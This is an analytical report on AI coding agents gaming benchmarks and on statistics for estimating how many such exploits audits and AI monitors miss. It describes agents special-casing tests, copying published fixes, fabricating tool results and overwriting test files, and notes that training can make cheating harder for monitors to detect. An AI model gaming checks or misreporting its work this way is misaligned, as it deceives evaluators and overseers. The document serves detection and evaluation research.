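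An agent can also cheat without a published fix if it knows the expected output. Luo and colleagues describe an example of this special-casing from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The agent had to work from an image, and the user had provided the first six characters of the correct answer. After viewing the image, the agent computed a chain of hashes, which are strings of characters that a formula produces from an input. It added a made-up constant to the input, the resulting hash began with the right six characters, and the grader gave the agent credit.

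Luo and colleagues found no justification for the constant and concluded that the agent had fitted its output to the clue instead of doing the intended computation. Coincidence is very unlikely, because if the hash used the usual 16 digits and letters, an arbitrary constant would produce the right six characters about once in 17 million tries.

Other cases are harder to classify. In another Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 wrote a program to reproduce an image. The model compared its result with the target, then added a rule that changed the brightness only in the parts of one row that didn't match. This raised the similarity from 98.8% to 99.4%, just above what was evidently a 99% pass mark. Scale AI's judges called the pass unearned but did not find enough evidence of a deliberate exploit.

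Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) studied this boundary in *EvilGenie*, using programming problems whose test files agents could read and edit. They counted special-casing the tests as reward hacking, but put "heuristic solutions" in a separate category, such as a program that works out the answer for small inputs and returns zero for all large ones. On 145 clear problems, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, special-cased the tests in 2.1% of runs and used a heuristic in 20.7%. Counting heuristics as reward hacking would make the rate about 11 times as high.

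Unfair tests seem to encourage special-casing. In nine other problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, special-cased four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. A solution without special-casing may not reliably pass such tests, so they can cause false passes as well as false fails.

### Retrieved fixes in Cursor's audit

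Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the highest effort setting. An AI auditor read each SWE-Bench Pro task and the full transcript, then judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor had no access to the run's pass or fail result, so the result could not influence its verdict.

The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the project's history in 9%. Cursor was still using some environments from before SWE-bench's repair.

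One agent that found the answer began by honestly trying to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The bug didn't appear because the installed version of jq was newer than the one with the bug. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix.

Cursor then re-ran the models without the project's history and with internet access limited to sites that supply software packages. It did the same on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

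| Benchmark | Model | Standard set-up | Routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55 of its 87 points, involved retrieving the fix. Closing the retrieval routes lowered its score by only 14 points. If the model still solved the tasks it had previously solved without retrieval, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved the fix (about 41 of the 55 points).

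This estimate is rough because the second score came from new attempts, which vary by chance. The stricter set-up also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation and the project's earlier history. If losing that help lowered the score, losing the answers accounts for fewer than 14 points of the drop. On the other hand, the model may have reproduced some fixes from its training data, which closing the routes cannot prevent.

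A 14-point error can still distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the standard set-up but by only 6 with the routes closed, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. GPT-5.5 also went from slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 to slightly behind it.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because Composer 2.5 competes with Claude. But Composer fell by 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, and its gap to Opus 4.8 grew from 12 points to 19. The results do favour Cursor in another way, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's own as an example. Jain reports no error rate for the AI auditor, so the 63% is less certain than the scores. The 63% also depends on the prompt, because the models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without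 stopping.

Extra tests would not have found these copied fixes. Yao and colleagues kept only new tests that the reference patch passed, so an exact copy of the patch passes them all. They refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five coding benchmarks, but almost none of those should be faithful copies. A benchmark can therefore have many passes from copied fixes and many from incorrect ones, and an audit that looks for one kind will mostly miss the other.

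### Scale AI's three verdicts

Scale AI's audit covered 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. Its judges labeled each pass legitimate, unearned, or a violation. A pass is legitimate if it reflects the ability the task is meant to measure, and unearned if it doesn't. A violation is an unearned pass whose transcript shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

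Two cases from MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, show how Luo and colleagues distinguished violations from passes that were only unearned. In one, a weather service returned an error, and the agent made up three temperatures and attributed them to Japan's weather agency. The judges called this a violation because one of the made-up temperatures was used in the calculation that the grader checked. In the other, the agent retrieved only the opening sentence of a web page but claimed that the article confirmed its answer, and it added an unsupported gallery number. The judges called this pass unearned but not a violation, because they could not show that the run got credit because of those claims.

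A program first scanned each transcript for warning signs, such as access to the project's history. One AI judge then gave a verdict, and a second argued against it. If they disagreed, another model decided. This process changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases. A pass counted as legitimate unless the judges found evidence against it.

Violations were most common on SWE-Bench Pro, in the version from before the V2 repair:

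| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

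The rise in the violation rate from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is probably steeper than it looks. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. With one attempt per task, its rate would probably have been below 24%.

OpenAI's rise is smaller if the count includes all unearned passes, not only violations. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations, but another 29 of its passes were unearned for other reasons. Its total rate of unearned passes was 30%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

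Most of the later fall came from fewer agents using reference solutions or other hidden answers. This could reflect a change in the models or a change in their access to the project's history and the internet. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not check that every model had the same access, so the fall does not prove that newer models are more honest.

The task selection also exaggerates the fall slightly. Each model's violation rate covers only the tasks it passed, so a task drops out of the newer model's rate if that model stops cheating and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67% rather than 73%, still far above Fable 5.1's 11%.

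These results also support the estimate from Cursor's figures that models can solve most of the tasks on which they cheat. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, with at most four violations. GPT-6 Astra failed eight of the 104 tasks, so it passed at least 63 of the 71 on which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, with no confirmed violations. The newer models may be more capable, so this is weaker evidence than re-running the same models would give.

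One task from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, required agents to reconstruct a description of a robot from its parts. Three models had passed by finding a published description online. After Scale AI blocked internet access, each model had three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

The study counted 196 violations by model and task, 138 of them (70%) on SWE-Bench Pro. No model's violation rate exceeded 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 or 4% on MCP Atlas. A model's violation rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will cheat on another with fewer available answers.

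### What kappa shows about the human check

Two of the study's authors independently labelled 39 transcripts to test the AI judges. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of them (87%). Their kappa was only 0.25, which seems inconsistent with such high agreement.

Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, and chance agreement is high when nearly all the items belong to one category. If two people each labeled a random 95% of transcripts as unearned, they would still agree on about 90% of them.

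Luo and colleagues do not publish the full breakdown, but they do say that the same author was harsher in every disagreement. Only one set of counts fits this and their other figures:

| | Harsher author: unearned | Harsher author: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other author: unearned | 33 | 0 |
| Other author: legitimate | 5 | 1 |

One author called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the other called 33 unearned. They agreed on 87% of the passes, but two people who assigned those numbers of labels at random would agree on about 83%. Dividing that 4.3-point difference by the 17.2 points between chance and perfect agreement gives the kappa of 0.25.

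The low kappa therefore comes mainly from the lopsided sample, not from the authors disagreeing about most transcripts. Still, the sample gives little evidence that they could tell legitimate passes from unearned ones, because they agreed that a pass was legitimate in only one case. Their disagreements ran in a consistent direction, which suggests that they applied different thresholds rather than making random mistakes.

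The sample cannot show how many unearned passes the AI judges missed, because the authors must have drawn most of it from runs that the judges had already flagged. Across the whole study, the judges found unearned passes on about 9% of the tasks that models had passed. At that rate, a random sample of 39 would contain about four unearned passes, but this one contained at least 33.

The sample can reveal false alarms, and the results on that point are encouraging. When the authors also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, they agreed with each other on 31 transcripts, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. This excludes the eight transcripts on which the authors disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

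Other audits have the same gap. Gabor and colleagues had people review the runs that their automated checks flagged, but only spot-checked the rest. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to audit 1,300 runs on 20 very long tasks. The judge found clear attempts to bypass the grader in 132 submissions, none of which earned credit. The benchmark's designers had tried to attack every task before release, so the defences may have stopped every attempt. But Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many exploits the audit missed, and that it cannot find one that leaves no trace.

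### Wrong fixes in training data

Developers also use automated tests to train coding models. They may train another model to imitate the runs that pass. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in rewarded runs more likely. When a false pass is used in training, the model learns to repeat the mistake or exploit on other tasks. An audit can later correct a benchmark score that a false pass inflated, but it does not undo what the model learned.

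Rajan audited 5,016 transcripts that researchers had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The researchers had kept each transcript because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared the patches with the correct fixes, ran many of the patches on cases described in the issues, and had AI models review the differences. The audit confirmed that 324 patches (6.5%) were wrong. For 290 of them, it also produced a new test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

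Some of the wrong fixes were incomplete, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Others treated the test as a special case. One skipped the exact item the test checked, and another detected the test's random-number settings and returned answers from a prepared table.

AI models again made all the judgments. In a first batch of 873 patches, one model marked 60 as wrong and a second marked 88, with 56 in common. The rate was therefore 6.4% counting only patches that both models marked as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one did. Rajan found lower rates in two other public training sets, 5.4% in one and 2.3% in the other.

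Even a small share of false passes can matter in reinforcement learning because failed attempts receive no reward. If a model solves a hard task honestly in one attempt out of 100 and passes with an exploit in three, the exploiting attempts receive three-quarters of the reward.

Several developers have seen models learn exploits this way. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment in which a model learned to look for later changes in environments that still contained the leaked history. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in an environment that made cheating easy, then tested them on HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems. One model's rate of reward hacking on that test rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards, although it had learned to cheat on different problems.

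The harm from weak tests alone may be smaller. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed the score on separate test problems by only 0.2 points. He makes no claim about how much the 324 wrong fixes affected the model. *Countdown-Code* used an environment designed to bring out cheating, so its 38% is not an estimate for ordinary training.

Developers now try to remove exploits before training begins. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports deleting leaked history, leftover build files and duplicate copies of projects after models had copied solutions from them. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had an AI agent attack the training environments, and it found many exploits that their existing clean-up did not cover. The model had not yet used these exploits in training, so reading the training transcripts could not have revealed them.

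## How to calculate a miss rate from an audit

Rajan's count of 324 wrong fixes, like most of the counts so far, includes only errors that somebody found. To turn such a count into a miss rate, auditors also need to estimate how many errors nobody found. Doctors, ecologists and proofreaders face the same problem, and their methods can be applied to benchmarks. Each method depends on assumptions that can easily be false in a real audit.

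### Re-checking a random sample of cleared items

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of the items a check cleared, examine them more carefully, and scale up the result. If k of the n sampled items are flawed and the check cleared C items in all:

missed errors ≈ C × k/n

miss rate ≈ missed errors / (caught errors + missed errors)

For example, the hypothetical check in the opening section caught 80 flawed items and cleared 920. If auditors re-check 230 of the 920 and find 5 flawed, they can estimate that the check missed 920 × 5/230 = 20 errors. With 80 errors caught and 20 missed, the miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Because the sample contained only 5 errors, the true rate could be from about 8% to 37%. The 71% for ImageNet came from the same calculation.

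The method assumes that the sample is random and that every verdict in the re-audit is correct. Many audits fail the first condition because they re-check only or mostly flagged items. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients get a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly after a positive screening test.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 are found to have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer.

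Among the people who had biopsies, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling up each group to include people who had no biopsy gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan missed about 43% of all cancers.

An audit that re-checks only flagged items can measure the original check's false alarms but not its misses, just as a scan would appear to miss nothing if nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy. The two rates can differ greatly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, rates 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detects only 8.1% of the known defects.

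Auditors may also check every item but examine the flagged ones more closely. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, doctors relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. If this follow-up is less reliable than the definitive test, it will overlook some clots the scan missed and make the scan look more accurate than it is. Benchmark auditors take the same risk when they review flagged transcripts in full and spot-check the rest.

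Scaling up corrects the bias, but the result is unstable if the sample contains few errors. In the cancer example, the estimate depends heavily on what the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans happen to find:

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

Cronin and Vickers found a published study in the same situation as the last row. Of 435 participants who took a test for a virus linked to cervical cancer, 122 also had the definitive examination. The study reported that the test missed no cases, but one missed case among those 122 would have raised the corrected miss rate from 0% to 30%.

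### When the sample contains no errors

If none of the n items in a sample is flawed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of flawed items is about 3/n. The statistician Hanley proposed this rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends it to surgeons.

To see why, suppose a share r of the items is flawed. The chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the limit is the r that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, r is about 3/n. The rule works well for samples above 30 and is fairly close even at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

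*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used three AI models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks and an AI judge to decide which of the passing runs were hacks. Researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack by hand and found no false alarms. If those 49 were typical, up to 3/49, or 6%, of the tasks the judge flagged could still be false alarms. The check did not measure how many hacks the judge mistook for honest solutions.

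The miss rate can be high even when an audit shows that the residual error rate is low. Suppose reviewers catch 20 cheating runs and clear 1,000 others. A second team re-reads 100 of the cleared runs and finds no cheating. Up to 3% of the cleared runs, or 30, could still involve cheating, so the reviewers may have missed 30 of 50 cases, or 60%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the second team would have to re-read about 630 of the 1,000 runs and find no cheating.

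### Comparing two independent checks

Auditors can also estimate the number of unseen errors from the overlap between two checks. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, discusses a version by the mathematician George Pólya. One proofreader finds a errors in a text, another finds b, and m of these are the same. The total number of errors is then roughly:

total ≈ a × b / m

The second proofreader found m of the a errors the first had found, a catch rate of m/a. If the second proofreader caught the same share of all the errors in the text, the total is b, the number of errors the second proofreader found, divided by m/a. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

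METR's AI monitor found four cases of reward hacking and its score filter found three, including two that the monitor also found. The formula gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR had seen. By this estimate, the monitor missed two of the six cases (33%), the score filter missed three (50%), and the two together missed one (17%).

These numbers are too small to support a firm estimate. If the score filter had missed one of the two shared cases, the counts would have been 4, 2 and 1, and the estimate would have risen to 8. If it had caught one more of the monitor's cases, the counts would have been 4, 4 and 3, and the estimate would have fallen to 5.3. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

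*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version that reduces bias in small samples by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. For METR's counts, that gives (5 × 4)/3 − 1 = 5.7. The 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 7.7, but the lower end is too low because METR had already confirmed five cases.

The upper end is also too optimistic. Suppose there were 20 cases, and one check found four of them and an independent check found three. The two checks would share at least two cases about 9% of the time. METR's counts are therefore only weak evidence against a total of 20, which would mean that the two filters together missed three-quarters of the cases.

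Even with large counts, the method needs conditions that audits rarely meet. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four:

- The set of cases is clearly defined and does not change between the checks.
- It is possible to tell when both checks have found the same case.
- The checks do not depend on each other.
- Every case is equally likely to be found by a given check.

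The last condition fails whenever some errors are blatant and others subtle. Suppose a benchmark has 50 blatant exploits and 50 subtle ones. Each of two checks catches 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so each finds 45. Their findings overlap on about 32 blatant exploits and almost no subtle ones. The formula therefore estimates a total of about 62 exploits instead of the actual 100. Together the checks find about 57 or 58, so they appear to have missed 8% of the exploits when they have actually missed 42%.

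METR's filters may well have had this problem. Both can easily catch a model that writes openly in its code about finding the answer and then gets an impossible score, but they could miss a less obvious exploit that raises the score only slightly.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the approach on software inspections by comparing the estimates with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. More checks also make it possible to test whether the checks depend on each other, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Extra checks may still not give a useful answer. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites an attempt to estimate the number of label errors from the overlap between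 several AI judges, which produced ranges that were valid but too wide to be of much use.

Sampling the items that every check cleared is more reliable. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched companies' annual reports for financial thresholds in their loan agreements. Other AI models then read a sample of the reports in full. They found a threshold in 16 of 220 reports where all four systems had agreed there was none. Allowing for how the researcher chose the sample, all four systems had missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that state one.

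None of the 16 was a clause that the systems were shown but overlooked, so more attentive models might not have helped. In a separate test from the same work, two AI models judged 100 quotations and agreed on 86. Two human experts both disagreed with the models' shared verdict on six of those 86.

### Planting known errors

An auditor who plants a known number of errors can measure reviewers' miss rate without estimating how many errors there were to find. If the reviewers find k of n planted errors, their miss rate is 1 − k/n. The auditor can then estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the number the reviewers found by their catch rate, k/n.

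If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, their miss rate is 25%. If they also find 30 real errors, the estimated total is 30/0.75 = 40, so they probably missed about 10. This assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones and that the reviewers work as they normally would.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. They took three published papers on ways of organising clinical work, disguised them, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each, and sent them to the reviewers over several months. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of the major errors.

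Training helped reviewers only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the same trial, reports that trained reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper and untrained reviewers found about two. The benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

The 70% may overstate how poorly the reviewers did. They knew the papers were part of a study, and some may have stopped once they had found enough flaws to reject a paper. Depending on their training, 76% to 92% of reviewers correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, so the miss rate for judging whether that paper was sound was only 8% to 24%. The same distinction matters for benchmarks, because an auditor needs to find only one serious flaw to discard a task but all of them to repair it.

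In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Re-running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

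| Outcome on tasks with a hidden defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as re-running the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

The participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects (61%). An auditor only has to notice a defect, and by that standard they missed 39 (55%). Most participants were intermediate programmers, so professional auditors might do better. The choice of defect mattered more than experience. Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the billing task but only 8% in another. A researcher who had planted only one of these two defects would have reported a failure rate of either 25% or 92%.

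In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so high confidence was not a reliable sign of success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem among people who read records of an agent's actions. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

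AI monitors can be tested in the same way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes *HackBench*, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The researchers used a language model to insert hacks into 128 honest transcripts and change the later outputs to match. The other 41 contained hacks that agents carried out on their own. A typical transcript had 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack.

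The best of eight monitors, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the hacking commands in each transcript, and the weakest found 33%, so their miss rates were 27% and 67%. These figures measure locating the exact commands, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that earlier tests made monitors look too good because they used fairly short transcripts and a narrow range of hacks.

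Planted errors may be much easier to find than real ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems caught about a third of known defects from real software projects, a miss rate of about 67%. The tasks and reviewers were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from planting the bugs. But a team that used the 1% figure to predict how many real defects it would miss could badly underestimate the number.

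### Correcting for false alarms

Auditors can also mark sound items as flawed, which inflates the number of flaws they report. This matters most when real flaws are rare, because there are then many sound items they could mark wrongly.

Suppose that 10 tasks in a benchmark of 1,000 are flawed. The auditors catch 80% of flawed tasks and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. They report 8 real flaws and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the flaws they "found" do not exist. With the same auditors, the share of false alarms falls quickly as real flaws become more common:

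| Tasks that are really flawed | Tasks the auditors call flawed | False alarms as a share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, works backwards from the reported rate to the true one. If p is the share of items the auditors call flawed, s is their catch rate and f is their false-alarm rate:

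true share of flawed items = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the first row, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. Auditors flag a share s of the flawed items and a share f of the sound ones. Adding these two groups of flags and solving for the share of items that are flawed gives the formula. The earlier correction of Aggarwal and Hu's 117 flagged tasks to just over 100 uses the same formula.

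The result is only as accurate as the values of s and f. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The standard error is therefore 3.7 percentage points, and the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

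Benchmark auditors can measure their false-alarm rate by mixing items known to be sound into the review. Those items must be about as difficult as the rest. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the formula to people who reviewed vibration recordings from industrial equipment. On the hardest recordings, the reviewers' false-alarm rate was 58%. For recordings with clear signs of a fault or of normal operation, the researchers assumed a rate of 5% to 10%.

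False alarms are a particular concern for audits that concentrate on suspicious items. OpenAI's engineers judged 59.4% of 138 often-failed SWE-bench tasks to be flawed. If they caught every flawed task and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, the true share would be 57%. If borderline tasks raised their false-alarm rate to 30%, the true share would be 42%. OpenAI's follow-up checks should have reduced false alarms, but the company did not report a false-alarm rate.

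Auditors' false alarms also distort a miss rate estimated from a sample of cleared items, because scaling up the sample's results multiplies the auditors' mistakes along with the real errors. For example, if the ImageNet experts had wrongly rejected 5% of correct labels, the true error rate among unflagged images would have been under 12% instead of the measured 16%.

### Errors that convince every auditor

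Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and 40 of those would look correct to any available expert. The first review catches 30 of the other 60. Auditors then re-check every cleared key and find the remaining 30. They will conclude that the review missed 30 of 60 wrong keys, or 50%, but it actually missed 70 of 100, or 70%, because it also missed the 40 that the audit couldn't detect.

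Comparing two expert teams would not reveal the other 40 either, because neither team would list any of them. The Rogan-Gladen formula could correct for them only if somebody knew the experts' true catch rate. Auditors usually measure that rate on items that other experts have already judged, which leaves out errors that also fooled those experts. AISI's test of its monitor has this limitation.

The same limit applies in other fields. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions about which publications belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 publications that proved eligible, seven had been kept by only one of the nine. Researchers could confirm a publication as eligible only if at least one of the original screening methods had selected it, so the study cannot count eligible publications that all those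 methods missed.

Planted errors are an exception, because the person who inserted an error knows it is there even if every reviewer accepts the item. But people can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and adding natural examples does not fully solve this. For HackBench, GPT-5.6 Sol screened transcripts for possible hacks before people reviewed the results, so any natural hack that looked honest to either would not have entered the test.

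Convincing errors may also become more common as auditors remove the obvious ones. METR notes OpenAI's finding that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways a monitor is less likely to detect. The measured miss rate could then fall while the true rate rises.

The best solution to this problem is a test that does not require anyone to recognise an error. An evaluator who suspects that models are copying published fixes can block access to the fixes and rerun the models, as Cursor did. If the score falls by more than chance and the loss of legitimate help can explain, some of the original passes depended on the fixes, even if the transcripts showed no sign of copying.

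*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places tempting shortcuts, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, in a set of command-line tasks. A program records whether the agent opens them, so no reviewer has to interpret the transcript. Every recorded access is real, but the program detects only the planted shortcuts, so the measured rates are lower limits.

Blocking an exploit also tests only for exploits that somebody suspects. An agent could exploit one task in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* by replacing a program with a fake, overwriting the test files, or writing the expected output directly into its answer. Blocking one of these methods would leave the other two, so the score might not change.

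A re-run also misses cheating on tasks that the model can solve honestly, as Cursor's results suggested. Noise may also hide small effects. With two independent sets of 500 tasks and a pass rate of about 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to five points. Re-running the same tasks reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

Wrong answer keys and faulty patches usually have no route to close. Running a faulty patch can expose a mistake nobody suspected, but only on an input that triggers the fault. The billing program would always have calculated the right total for a customer without refunds.
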